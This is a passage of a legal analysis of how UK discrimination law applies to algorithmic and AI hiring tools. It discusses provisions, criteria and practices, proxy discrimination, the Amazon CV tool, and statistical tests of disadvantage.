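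A claimant can also rely on the combined effect of two PCPs that the same employer applies to her. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted this in *F Djalo v Secretary of State for Justice* (2025) and rejected an argument that a PCP has to fit into a single sentence. This helps claimants challenge scoring tools, because a deduction for career gaps may exclude nobody until the employer sets a high cut-off.

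A claimant's own rejection is not a good provision, criterion or practice (PCP). Simler LJ explained in *Ishola* that the employer has to justify the rule or process that led to the disadvantage, not the disadvantage itself.

### Choosing a PCP without seeing the tool

An applicant usually has to choose which provision, criterion or practice (PCP) to challenge before she knows how the employer used the software, or whether software rejected her at all. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, faced this problem in *Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022), a race discrimination claim about facial recognition. Uber Eats had suspended him and told him that he had failed a check comparing his selfie with his profile photograph. He named five PCPs, including having to use the app's identity check, the facial recognition software, deactivation itself, and deactivation without a human review of the photographs.

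Uber disputed most of the alleged PCPs. It said that couriers could always choose a human check, so it had never required a computer check. It also said that Manjang had passed all 36 of his computer checks, that a human reviewer had decided his one recorded failure, and that the suspension had followed unusual activity on his account. Its barrister argued that deactivation could not be a PCP in any case, because losing an account cannot make someone more likely to fail an earlier check.

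Manjang asked to add human checks as an alternative PCP, and the employment judge agreed. Uber had accepted that the reasons it originally gave him were wrong, and he had learned of the new explanation only from its defence. The judge also refused to strike out the claim, because it would not be fair to reach a conclusion about any PCP without full disclosure. The same judge confirmed that refusal on reconsideration in *Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023). A 17-day final hearing was due in November 2024, but *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reported a settlement that March, so no tribunal decided whether the software was a PCP. The procedural decisions suggest that a rejected applicant should name the tool and the human decision as alternative PCPs from the start.

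### A model retrained every month

If the vendor retrains the model each month on new hiring data, an application that passes in February might fail in March. The employer's use of a regularly updated tool is still a practice, and each version is also a PCP in its own right because it is used on everyone who applies that month. A claim about a single feature, such as a deduction for career gaps, is less secure because the next update could remove that feature.

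Choosing the period is difficult. Suppose the 2,000 applications arrive evenly over five months, and the March version passes 36 of 200 women and 38 of 200 men. A woman rejected in March could name the continuing use of the tool as the practice and rely on the five-month pass rates of 13% for women and 20% for men. The employer would reply that the version that rejected her passed 18% of women and 19% of men, so whatever disadvantaged women in other months did not affect her. If March had been the worst month, she would do better to name that version, and the March applicants would be the natural pool. She could not name the continuing practice and then count only March, because that would repeat the mistake in *Royal Parks*.

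### A language model that gives two scores to one CV

A language model might give the same CV 72 on one run and 68 on the next. An employer that runs the model once for each applicant and rejects anyone who scores below 70 still has a PCP, because it applies that procedure to everybody. This is so even if a single rejection at 68 looks like a one-off accident. Drawing lots would also be a practice, even though nobody could predict the result. Over many applicants, the random variation should not hide a substantial difference between women and men.

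The claimant must show that the PCP put her at the same disadvantage as other women, which is difficult when the model's results vary between runs. If her CV would get through on four runs out of ten, but on six if the model ignored her career gap, the model has reduced her chance of an interview. Nobody can say, however, whether she would otherwise have had one on this occasion. The employer could call it bad luck, and she could answer that the lower chance is itself the disadvantage. Her answer seems better, because the employer chose a procedure that depends on luck, but neither *Starmer* nor *Ishola* settles the point.

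### A tool set up differently for each vacancy

A recruiter may choose new settings, or write a new instruction for a language model, for each vacancy. Even if nobody uses them again, they apply to every applicant for that job, so they are a PCP under both *Starmer* and *Ishola*. But a vacancy with only 12 women and 15 men among its applicants will rarely produce convincing statistics.

The claimant could instead name the employer's general practice of setting up the tool separately for each job without checking the effect on women. That gives her more data, but settings that disadvantage women in one job may favour them in another, so the combined figures could show no disadvantage. Krupiy cites a similar problem raised by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, who found it hard to apply the Act to a system that is accurate in one geographical area but not in another. The PCP that fits the facts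 best may be the one with the least evidence.

She also cannot simply complain that other vacancies had better settings. In *Djalo*, an outsourced cleaner at the Ministry of Justice challenged the gap between her pay and that of the ministry's own staff. The appeal tribunal held that the gap resulted from two different PCPs, whereas section 19 requires the same PCP to apply to both groups. It thought that a reworded version, a requirement to be directly employed to get the higher pay, was at least arguable as a PCP, but this failed because the ministry had not applied it to her. Suppose an employer uses software to screen applicants for clerical jobs, who are mostly women, but has people screen applicants for engineering jobs, who are mostly men. A clerical applicant might similarly argue that the employer required people to apply for an engineering job to have a human read their CV. The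 employer would probably reply that applicants for such different jobs are not comparable.

### A score that a recruiter may ignore

Employers may say, as Uber did, that nobody had to rely on the computer. A claimant can still identify a PCP if she describes it accurately. A score can be a criterion even if the employer allows exceptions. But if she says that applicants had to score 70, and recruiters regularly interviewed people who scored less, the employer can deny that it applied that rule. *Allen* shows that a tribunal must take seriously the degree of compulsion in her wording. It would be safer to describe the PCP as the practice of giving recruiters scores to use when choosing whom to interview.

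The comparison should then include what the recruiters did. If they interviewed everyone the tool recommended, plus 60 women and 40 men it had marked down, the share interviewed would rise from 13% to 19% of women and from 20% to 24% of men. A recruiter who ignored the scores would break the link between the tool and the disadvantage, but the employer would need more than a written policy to prove that this had happened. Given the Information Commissioner's doubts about human involvement, a tribunal would have reason to ask how often recruiters departed from the scores.

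## When a model discriminates directly and no justification is allowed

An employer can justify only a neutral PCP. If a screening tool discriminates directly against a woman, its accuracy is no defence. A claimant will therefore want to know whether she can bring a claim for direct discrimination before she argues about proportionality.

Judges recognise two kinds of direct discrimination. Both were discussed in *R (E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), a Supreme Court race claim about a Jewish school in London that gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that Lord Mance and Lord Clarke distinguished a condition that is inherently racial from a decision that is subjectively racial because race affected the reasons for it. A good motive is not a defence to either. The same distinction applies to sex, so a model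 may discriminate directly because one of its criteria corresponds exactly to sex, or because it has learned a recruiter's prejudice.

The line between direct and indirect discrimination can be hard to draw even without software. The nine justices in *JFS* split five to four on whether the school had discriminated directly. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, two of the four dissenters thought the school had discriminated indirectly and failed to justify its policy.

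### A criterion that corresponds exactly to sex

In *James v Eastleigh*, the council let people who had reached state pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61. She swam free because the pension age for women was 60, but he had to pay because it was 65 for men. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it looked at the council's reason for the policy, which was not his sex. The House of Lords asked instead whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex. Under this test, according to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the council's intention, motive, reason and purpose were irrelevant.

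The UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018), a case from Northern Ireland, shows how strict the requirement of exact correspondence is. A bakery refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" because its owners objected to the message on religious grounds. The trial judge held that support for gay marriage was "indissociable" (inseparable) from sexual orientation. Lady Hale disagreed, because people of every orientation support gay marriage. She contrasted the case with pension age in *James*, and with *Preddy v Bull* (2013), where hotel owners let double rooms to married couples but not to civil partners when only a man and a woman could marry.

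*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that a criterion can discriminate directly without disadvantaging every member of the protected group, but in the British cases everyone it disadvantages must belong to that group. Most women who apply for a job are not pregnant, but an employer who rejects pregnant applicants rejects only women. The European Court of Justice relied on this in *Dekker* (1990), where an employer rejected its selection committee's preferred applicant because she was pregnant and it feared the cost of her absence. Section 18 of the Equality Act now covers most such cases separately, and it has no justification defence either.

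Under these cases, whether an employer can try to justify a deduction depends on what triggers it. If a tool takes off points when a CV mentions maternity leave, the employer will almost certainly have no defence. If it takes off the same points for any year out of work, men who have been ill, unemployed or looking after a parent lose them too, and the employer can try to justify the deduction.

The rule is harder to apply to a bonus than to a penalty, but the better view is that a bonus no woman can earn is direct discrimination. Suppose a tool adds points for having attended a boys' school. Only men can earn them, but most men do not, so the people who miss out include both women and men. This does not literally meet the requirement that everyone at a disadvantage must be a woman. However, the hotel owners in *Preddy* lost even though they also refused double rooms to unmarried heterosexual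 couples. Kelly-Lyth also concludes that a model discriminates directly if it gives a lower score for the name of a girls' school than for the name of a boys' school.

### When the overlap is 90 or 80 per cent

Few features in a screening model correspond exactly to sex. Kelly-Lyth considers whether a feature has to overlap completely with a protected characteristic, or whether 90% or 80% would be enough. Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis, two scholars of European equality law, first raised this question and found no answer in the European case law.

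After *Lee*, a criterion is not directly discriminatory in British law just because 90% of the people it disadvantages are women. Suppose a tool deducts points for playing netball, and 90 women and 10 men mention netball in their applications. The men lose points for the same reason as the women, so the criterion is neutral and the women must claim indirect discrimination. The men may also have a claim, under section 19A. The result is the same with 99 women and one man, so a single man can give the employer a defence it would not otherwise have. This seems arbitrary, but employers and claimants at least know where the line is.

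European law may define direct discrimination more broadly. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a workplace ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require their followers to wear a head covering. Weerts and colleagues point out that such a ban also affects people who wear a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. The judgment came after the UK had left the EU and does not bind British tribunals, though they may take it into account.

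Weerts and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination depends on a deterministic link, not on the percentage. As they read the cases, the courts require that the criterion would not have applied to the claimant but for her protected characteristic. They place a merely probable link under indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has said this explicitly, and that the "but for" question simplifies how judges decide these cases.

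They illustrate the difference with a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. In the column for each person's relationship to the householder, 19,715 men and one woman are listed as "Husband", and 2,328 women and three men are listed as "Wife". The link between these labels and sex follows from what the words mean, so the four exceptions, which are probably recording errors, should not matter. All 23 people from Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. That overlap is 100%, but the group is very small, and nobody can say that these people would have come from a different country but for their race.

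A developer relying on a single summary statistic could easily miss the problem with "Husband" and "Wife". The association between the relationship column as a whole and sex is only 0.271, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (interchangeable), because other categories, such as "Unmarried", include many women and many men. To find the problem, the developer has to check each category separately.

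### Many weak proxies together

Several features that each weakly indicate an applicant's sex can together reveal it with near certainty. Suppose that women and men apply in equal numbers and that each of ten features is twice as common on women's CVs as on men's. If the features are independent, each one that appears on a CV doubles the odds that a woman wrote it. Three features make the odds 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. All ten make them 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Real features overlap, so a model would need more than ten to reach that probability, but a language model can use the whole CV.

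Weerts and colleagues call such a combination a complex proxy. They give the example of a boys' school that later became mixed. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals much about someone's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man. Requiring both would be direct discrimination. It is much less clear how a court would treat a combination of hundreds of features that identifies women correctly 99.9% of the time. On a strict reading of *Lee*, that is still not an exact correspondence.

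A tool may be able to work out an applicant's sex without acting on it, so Weerts and colleagues split the test into two parts. Proxy capacity means that a feature, or a combination of features, is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. Proxy use means that the feature made the claimant's result worse. It must have had a significant influence, but it need not be the main cause. A woman whose CV mentions a women's football club has no direct discrimination claim on that basis if the tool rejected her only because she lacked an engineering degree.

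A developer can estimate how well a tool's features can act as a proxy for sex by training a second model to predict applicants' sex from them. The second model should be the same type as the tool, because a simpler one may miss combinations that the tool can find. The developer then has to guard against coincidence, since a search through thousands of combinations will find some that match sex only in the sample.

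To test for proxy use, the developer changes the feature and runs the application again. This is easy for a word such as "women's" but very hard for a diffuse feature such as writing style, because nobody can say exactly how the same letter would read if a man had written it. The method is therefore best at finding the crudest proxies.

### A model that has learned prejudice

A recruiter who unconsciously marks women down discriminates directly. The House of Lords established this in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), a race case, and the same rule applies to sex. The decision is direct discrimination if the applicant's sex influenced it, even if the recruiter's criteria all look neutral.

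Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Kelly-Lyth extended this to software in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (*Modern Law Review*). As Kelly-Lyth restates the argument, a model may learn to rate one group's traits more highly because that group is overrepresented in the training data, which may itself result from bias in the people who made the earlier decisions. The model then does the same thing as an unconsciously biased recruiter, and the law should treat the two alike. Under this argument, the slow speech, active verbs and sports in her example of a suitability score need not correspond exactly to sex, as long as the model rates them highly because past recruiters preferred men.

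The argument is attractive because without it, an employer could gain a defence by replacing a biased recruiter with a model that imitates him. The recruiter discriminates directly, but the model would be treated as discriminating only indirectly.

In *CLFIS (UK) Ltd v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager does not discriminate directly by relying in good faith on information tainted by a colleague's prejudice. The claimant has to complain about the colleague's act instead. An employer could argue that its model is in the same position as the manager and so does not discriminate directly. A woman whom the model rejects could not easily complain about the recruiters whose past decisions it was trained on, because they rejected other people.

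Kelly-Lyth answers that the employer itself is responsible for its process. If a paper form takes five points off anyone who attended a girls' school, the employer is liable whatever the scorer was thinking. This is convincing for the girls' school, which is an inherently discriminatory criterion, but less so for a collection of weak proxies, where the claim depends on how someone reached the decision. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, which the same three academics wrote with Hilde Weerts a year later, leaves out subjective discrimination, explaining that judges have decided those cases intuitively, on their facts, and have not produced a test that could be applied to a machine. Kelly-Lyth's argument is plausible but untested.

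### Amazon's CV tool

A tribunal would have to answer many questions about Amazon's recruiting tool, the most familiar example of a biased screening tool. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people who knew about the project. Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh and, from 2014, built programs to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, for particular jobs and locations, to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

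By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would be neutral to others. Amazon had disbanded the team behind the system by the start of 2017.

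Suppose an employer had used this tool to reject women for jobs in Britain. The deduction for the two colleges comes closest to an inherently discriminatory criterion, and Kelly-Lyth cites the Amazon report as an analogy for her girls' school example. The employer's best reply would be to find a man with a degree from one of the colleges, which is possible because some American women's colleges admit men to postgraduate courses. Under *Lee*, that might be enough to make the criterion neutral. That result would be unattractive, because hardly any of the people affected would be men.

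The word "women's" is harder to classify. It does not correspond exactly to the applicant's sex, because a man who coaches a women's rugby team would lose marks too. But unlike a pension age, it refers explicitly to sex, so a tribunal might decide that it is not a proxy. Section 13 covers less favourable treatment because of "a protected characteristic", which need not be the claimant's own, so the coach might also have a direct claim. Verbs such as "executed" are much easier to classify. Plenty of women use them, so a preference for them is indirect discrimination unless the claimant can show that the model learned the preference from prejudiced recruiters.

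Dastin's report does not establish that. It describes models that learned from CVs submitted to Amazon, but not what outcome they predicted. Atkinson, on the UK Labour Law Blog (2020), attributed the bias to the lack of women in the technology industry. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* for the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly argued that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data will reproduce the existing workforce. Under either explanation, the bias could arise without any recruiter having been prejudiced.

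In an invented example, an employer has received 1,000 applications from men and 100 from women, and hired 10% of each. A model that predicts who was hired would have no basis for penalising the word "women's", because applicants who used it did as well as everyone else. If the recruiters had hired only 5% of the women, the model would give the word a negative weight because it would predict rejection. But a model that scores CVs by their similarity to past ones could mark the word down in both cases, because it is rare. Only the model that learned from the lower hiring rate could have learned prejudice from recruiters' decisions, and even then the claimant would have to rule out other reasons for the 5%.

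She would also have to show that the tool affected her. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters never relied on the rankings alone, and that the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

### The view that most algorithmic bias is indirect

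Many writers would classify nearly all of this as indirect discrimination. In the simplest version of their view, which *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* takes, discrimination is direct when a model explicitly uses a feature such as gender or race as an input. *Algorithmic discrimination*, which focuses on American law, classifies a hiring tool that picks people who resemble current high performers as disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

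Sargeant and Magnusson regard the input-based view as a mistake about British law, imported from the United States. They are right that it is inconsistent with *James*, where the council never asked whether a swimmer was a man or a woman. A more careful version of the view would accept *James* and still treat learned prejudice as indirect. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that someone discriminates directly if he treats a person adversely and regards her protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A statistical model does not regard anything as a reason, so on that definition an employer who is unaware of the model's bias would not discriminate directly by using it.

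There are practical arguments too. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* argues that indirect discrimination deals better with proxies because it looks at the effects of apparently neutral measures. A claimant then doesn't need to find out what the model learned or from whom, and an employer can defend a tool that is imperfect but useful. Suppose a company replaces managers who are strongly biased against women with a model that has learned a weaker form of the same bias. If that is direct discrimination, the company is liable and cannot argue in its defence that women are better off than before.

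That last point can be argued either way, because a mildly prejudiced manager also discriminates directly, and nobody suggests that he should have a defence because his predecessor was worse. Still, the opposing view is probably closer to what a British tribunal would do with a typical model today. Under *Lee*, only exact proxies count, *Reynolds* makes it difficult to attribute one person's prejudice to another person's decision, and no British judgment has yet applied subjective discrimination to a model. A claimant with evidence of prejudice in the training data should plead direct discrimination, with indirect discrimination as an alternative.

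### Telling prejudice from a real difference

If a criterion corresponds exactly to sex, a real difference between women and men does not justify using it. Insurers once charged women less because women tend to drive more safely than men, but in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice held that insurers could not use sex to set premiums.

A claim that a model has learned prejudice depends on why the model scores women lower. It may do so because past managers underrated them, or because the women in the data did less well at the work for some other reason. Both causes can produce identical figures. Suppose that 60% of an employer's recruits do good work, women and men alike, but managers give a good rating to 60% of the men and only 48% of the women. A model that predicts ratings, and has enough proxies to detect sex, will give men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.48. If instead the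 managers are fair and only 48% of the women do good work, the ratings and scores will be the same.

Sargeant and Magnusson describe the problem in terms of estimation error, the difference between the model's score p̂ and the true probability p:

ε = p̂ − p.

They argue that this error should not differ, on average, between women and men who have the same legitimate features. In the example with biased managers, the average error is 0.48 − 0.60 = −0.12 for women and zero for men. With fair managers, it is zero for both. But nobody observes p, and an employer who checks the scores against the ratings will find no error in either case, because the ratings contain the prejudice.

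Other evidence is therefore needed, such as sales figures or work that someone marked without knowing who did it. Even sales figures can mislead. In a variation on Kelly-Lyth's example, slow speech and active verbs predict high sales, but only because clients prefer to buy from men. The model then predicts whom clients will like. An employer may not treat women worse because its clients want it to, so Kelly-Lyth argues that using the model for promotions could be direct discrimination even though its predictions are correct.

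A model can also disadvantage women because its training data includes too few of them, even without prejudice or any real difference between the sexes. Kelly-Lyth gives the example of facial recognition software that is trained mostly on photographs of white men and fails to recognise Black women. She finds it artificial to deny that these women are at a disadvantage because of their race and sex, but accepts that existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover their case.

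### Why removing sex from the inputs settles neither question

Employers and vendors often say that a tool cannot discriminate because it never receives an applicant's sex. This claim has some legal basis in the United States. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars there have thought a model must exclude protected characteristics to avoid the American equivalent of direct discrimination, and that excluding them is enough unless someone deliberately chose the other variables to disadvantage a group.

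In Britain, removing sex from the model's inputs does not rule out either kind of direct claim. If the model still has access to "maternity leave" or the name of a girls' school, it has a criterion that corresponds exactly or almost exactly to sex. If recruiters preferred men, the model can reproduce their preference through sports, verbs and dozens of other weak proxies. Weerts and colleagues note that when the target variable is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. If a vendor also removes names, the tool will pass any name-swap audit but may still mark down an applicant for having captained the women's chess club.

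Including sex in a model's data does not prove direct discrimination either. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that British law does not generally prohibit a decision-maker from knowing or considering a protected characteristic. The claimant has to show that doing so led to less favourable treatment. Whether an employer may deliberately use sex to correct a biased model is a separate question. But an employer who deletes the information altogether, rather than keeping it separate from the model for testing, will find it harder to discover whether the tool infers applicants' sex from other data.

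## Showing that women or men are put at a particular disadvantage

A claimant alleging indirect discrimination has to show that the PCP disadvantages her sex and that it disadvantaged her too. With a screening tool, she usually starts by deciding which applicants to compare, working out the shares of women and men who got through, and asking whether the difference is large enough. Then she has to connect that difference to her own rejection. *Essop* is the closest British authority, because nobody could explain why the test in that case produced the results it did.

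### The skills test in *Essop*

The Home Office required staff who wanted promotion to certain grades to pass a Core Skills Assessment. The test was the same whatever the job, and those who passed went on to a second test for the particular post. In 2010 Pearn Kandola, a firm of occupational psychologists, reported to the Home Office on the results. According to the judgment in *Essop*, the pass rate of minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Chance alone would produce either gap about once in a thousand times. Because these percentages are ratios between pass rates, if half the white candidates had passed, about a fifth of the minority ethnic candidates would have.

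Forty-nine employees who had failed the test brought claims, and six of the claims served as test cases. The employment judge held that the claimants had to prove why their groups did worse. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, the Court of Appeal agreed with the employment judge, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for the claimants. Lady Hale pointed out that no version of the definition since 1975 had required an explanation. The law requires a causal link between the PCP and the disadvantage, not between the disadvantage and the protected characteristic. A group may do worse for genetic or social reasons, or because of another rule, and the reason need not be unlawful or within the employer's control.

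The Supreme Court decided a second case, *Naeem*, in the same judgment. Muslim prison chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811, because pay rose with length of service and the Prison Service had employed no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002. The Court of Appeal had thought that the Muslim chaplains' later start dates were unrelated to their religion. Lady Hale replied that the same could be said of almost any reason for a disadvantage, since there is "nothing peculiar to womanhood" in doing most of the caring for a family. An employer therefore cannot answer a sex discrimination claim by saying that its model penalises career gaps rather than women.

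These rulings help claimants challenge statistical models, because a claimant who has the selection rates does not need the model's weights or an expert to interpret them. Lady Hale warned that a correlation is not the same as a causal link, but where software rejects everyone who scores below the same cut-off, the link between the PCP and the rejections is plain.

### Who belongs in the pool

In *Naeem*, Lady Hale relied on the statutory code of practice on employment, under which the pool is everyone the PCP affects and no one else. The appeal tribunal had counted only chaplains employed since 2002, which removed the difference the claimant was complaining about. Lady Hale held that there was no warrant for leaving the others out. She also cited the principle that a pool must not incorporate the disputed condition. For example, if the dispute is about a deduction for career gaps, the employer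 cannot confine the pool to applicants without gaps.

In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied these principles to a nurse's working hours. Gemma Dobson, a community nurse with three children, two of them disabled, had worked only on Wednesdays and Thursdays for years. In 2016 the trust asked her to work flexibly, including an occasional weekend, and dismissed her when she could not. The employment tribunal compared her with her team of nine women and one man, in which everyone but her could comply. This was the wrong pool, because the trust required all its community nurses to work flexibly. The appeal tribunal said identifying the pool is a matter of logic once the PCP is clear. If there are several logical pools, a tribunal can choose the one that tests the allegation realistically.

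The natural pool for a screening tool is everyone whose application it scored. However, *Does statistical bias equal discrimination* (2023), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the usual pool for a recruitment criterion as the people who would be eligible for the job but for that criterion. The two pools can give different results. Suppose that the job in the invented example requires a driving licence, which 400 of the 1,000 women and 200 of the 1,000 men lack, and that the tool selected none of them. Among applicants with a licence, the tool selected 130 of 600 women (21.7%) and 200 of 800 men (25%), so the gap falls from 7 percentage points to 3.3. If the job really does need a licence, the smaller pool is the fairer test of the tool, because applicants without one would have been rejected anyway. A claimant who doubts the need for a licence should challenge that requirement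 as a separate PCP.

Combining figures for different jobs can also show a gap between women and men that does not exist within either job. Suppose instead that the 2,000 applications were for two jobs, one clerical and one in engineering, and that the tool put through 10% of clerical applicants and 30% of engineering applicants, regardless of sex. If 850 women and 500 men applied for the clerical job, and 150 women and 500 men for the engineering job, the tool would again put through 130 women and 200 men in total. The women did worse overall only because more of them applied for the job with the lower pass rate. Section 23 of the Act requires that there be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the cases compared, and an employer could rely on this to insist on a separate comparison for each job.

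### How large the gap must be

Section 19 does not say how large a disadvantage has to be, and there is more than one way to measure it. In the invented example of 2,000 decisions, women are 35% less likely than men to get through, but only 9% more likely to be rejected. They make up half of the applicants and 52% of those rejected. Mishcon de Reya notes that courts have been inconsistent about which comparison to use, and that each side tends to choose the one that helps its case.

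The best-known sex discrimination case on the size of the gap between men and women is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000) (*Seymour-Smith*). In 1985 the government extended to all employers a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. Two women dismissed in 1991, after between one and two years, argued that the rule indirectly discriminated against women. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify. The gap stayed between 7.1 and 8.8 percentage points until 1991, then narrowed to 4.3 points by 1993.

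The test then was whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men could comply. The European Court of Justice thought the 1985 figures did not appear to meet this test, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. Three of the five Law Lords found that this gap met that standard. Lord Nicholls, giving the main speech for the majority, called the figures "borderline country". Lord Slynn, dissenting on this point, thought it odd to find no discrimination in 1985 but to find it in 1991, when the gap had narrowed slightly. The women still lost, because the majority held that the government had justified the rule.

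In *Seymour-Smith*, women were 11% less likely than men to qualify but 38% more likely not to, although the gap in percentage points is the same either way. Lord Nicholls left open whether the second figure could be used in a suitable case. In a recruitment exercise that rejects most applicants, comparing success rates is more informative, because a rejected applicant loses one of a small number of places.

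In *London Underground v Edwards*, the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of discrimination based on an even smaller gap. Susan Edwards, a train operator and single mother, could not work a new shift roster. According to The Independent's *New roster created discrimination on sex ground* (1998), a law report of the decision, all 2,023 male operators could comply and so could 20 of the 21 women, which is 100% against 95.2%. Because there were so few women, one more who could not comply would have doubled their failure rate to nearly 10%, whereas one man who could not comply would have barely changed the men's.

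The tribunal based its finding about women as a group on one woman, the only operator unable to comply. If sex had made no difference, the chance that this operator would be a woman would have been only 21 in 2,044, or about 1%. The tribunal also knew that most single parents looking after a child are women. Thompsons' *London Underground Limited v Edwards (No.2)* (1998), a note by a firm of trade union solicitors, says that the court refused to lay down a rule of thumb for small differences, and that the decision does little to help women in mostly female workforces such as the health service.

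Both cases applied the older and stricter wording. Lady Hale said in *Homer*, in a passage quoted in *Dobson*, that the present wording was meant to do away with arguments about "how great the disparity had to be". A gap that was enough in 1998 or 2000 should therefore be enough now. Judges still sometimes ask for a large gap, however, and Mishcon de Reya lists phrases from the cases such as "considerably more" and "far more". The 7-point gap in the invented example lies between the gaps in *Edwards* and *Seymour-Smith*, but the women's rate is only 0.65 of the men's, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 in those cases. A tribunal would very probably find a particular disadvantage.

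### Statistical significance and the four-fifths rule

A tribunal will also want to know whether the gap could be an accident. The usual test assumes that the tool treats women and men alike and asks how often chance would still produce a gap this large. It divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would normally vary by chance:

z = (0.20 − 0.13) / √[0.165 × 0.835 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.07 / 0.0166 ≈ 4.2.

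Here 0.165 is the selection rate across all 2,000 applicants, and 0.835 is the rejection rate. By chance alone, a z-score falls beyond 2 in either direction in slightly fewer than one comparison in 20, and beyond 4.2 in about one in 40,000.

The same selection rates can be much weaker evidence of a real difference when there are fewer applicants. If 13 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men got through, z would be only 1.3, and chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. With very large numbers, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If a tool put through 19.5% of 100,000 women and 20% of 100,000 men, z would be 2.8. Significance is evidence that a gap is real, but it does not show that the gap is large enough to matter. In *Seymour-Smith* the European Commission proposed that a statistically significant difference alone should be enough, but the European Court kept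 the "considerably smaller" test.

The four-fifths rule, which the Information Commissioner found many vendors using, measures only the size of the gap between the women's and men's rates. American federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting selection tests that might be discriminatory. The women's rate in the invented example is 0.65 of the men's, below the threshold of 0.8, so the tool fails. But neither the Equality Act nor the British cases adopt this threshold. In the two leading sex cases, *Seymour-Smith* and *Edwards*, the claimants proved disadvantage even though the ratios were comfortably above 0.8. Thompsons' *London Underground Ltd v Edwards (No 2)* (1997) reports that the Employment Appeal Tribunal in *Edwards* said it would be "a misuse of authority" to turn a proportion from one case into a yardstick for another. An employer in Britain should therefore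 not treat a vendor's statement that its tool passes the four-fifths rule as evidence that the tool is lawful.

### Disadvantage without statistics

Gemma Dobson had no figures about other nurses, and the employment tribunal rejected her claim partly for that reason. The appeal tribunal held that this was a mistake. Courts can take judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without evidence because it is well established. They had many times taken judicial notice that women do more childcare than men and that this limits the hours they can work. The appeal tribunal held that the employment tribunal should have done the same, because Dobson had said in her claim that women were more likely to be looking after children.

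Judicial notice that women bear more of the childcare does not prove that every working pattern disadvantages them. The appeal tribunal gave the example of letting staff choose any eight hours within a fixed window, which might suit parents well. Under the trust's rule, by contrast, the trust decided when the nurses would work. A PCP can disadvantage people without making compliance impossible, so it did not matter that a nurse could comply with difficulty or by passing the childcare to somebody else.

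A claimant could use *Dobson* against a tool that deducts points for career gaps. Lady Hale noted in *Essop* that courts had already accepted, in equal pay cases, that rewarding length of service can disadvantage women because of career breaks for childcare. A tribunal might well take the same view of a penalty for the breaks themselves, without seeing any selection rates. *Dobson* is much less help to a claimant who challenges the tool as a whole. A tribunal cannot take judicial notice of how an unfamiliar model treats women's applications, especially when audits have found that many language models slightly favour women. She could give evidence of her own rejection, and the appeal tribunal accepted that an individual's experience can support a finding about the group, but one rejection is very weak evidence of how the tool treats other women. She therefore depends more on the employer's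 figures when less is known about how the model works, and obtaining them is a matter of evidence and disclosure.

Dobson proved disadvantage but still lost her case, because the employment tribunal reconsidered it and found the rule justified. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld that decision in *Mrs Gemma Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* in February 2026, almost nine years after her dismissal.

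### The claimant's own rejection

The claimant must also have suffered "that disadvantage", meaning the same disadvantage as the group. In *Essop*, the Home Office argued that it was impossible to tell whether a claimant had suffered it without knowing why the group did worse. Lady Hale answered that the disadvantage was failing the test. Members of the group were more likely to fail, and each claimant who failed had suffered that disadvantage.

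The Home Office also objected that undeserving candidates could benefit from the claims of deserving ones. In the invented example, if the tool had put women through at the men's rate, 70 more would have succeeded and the other 800 it rejected would still have failed. Nobody can tell which women are the 70. On Lady Hale's approach, all 870 can say that they suffered the disadvantage. This is generous to most of them, but if each woman had to prove she was one of the 70, none of them could claim.

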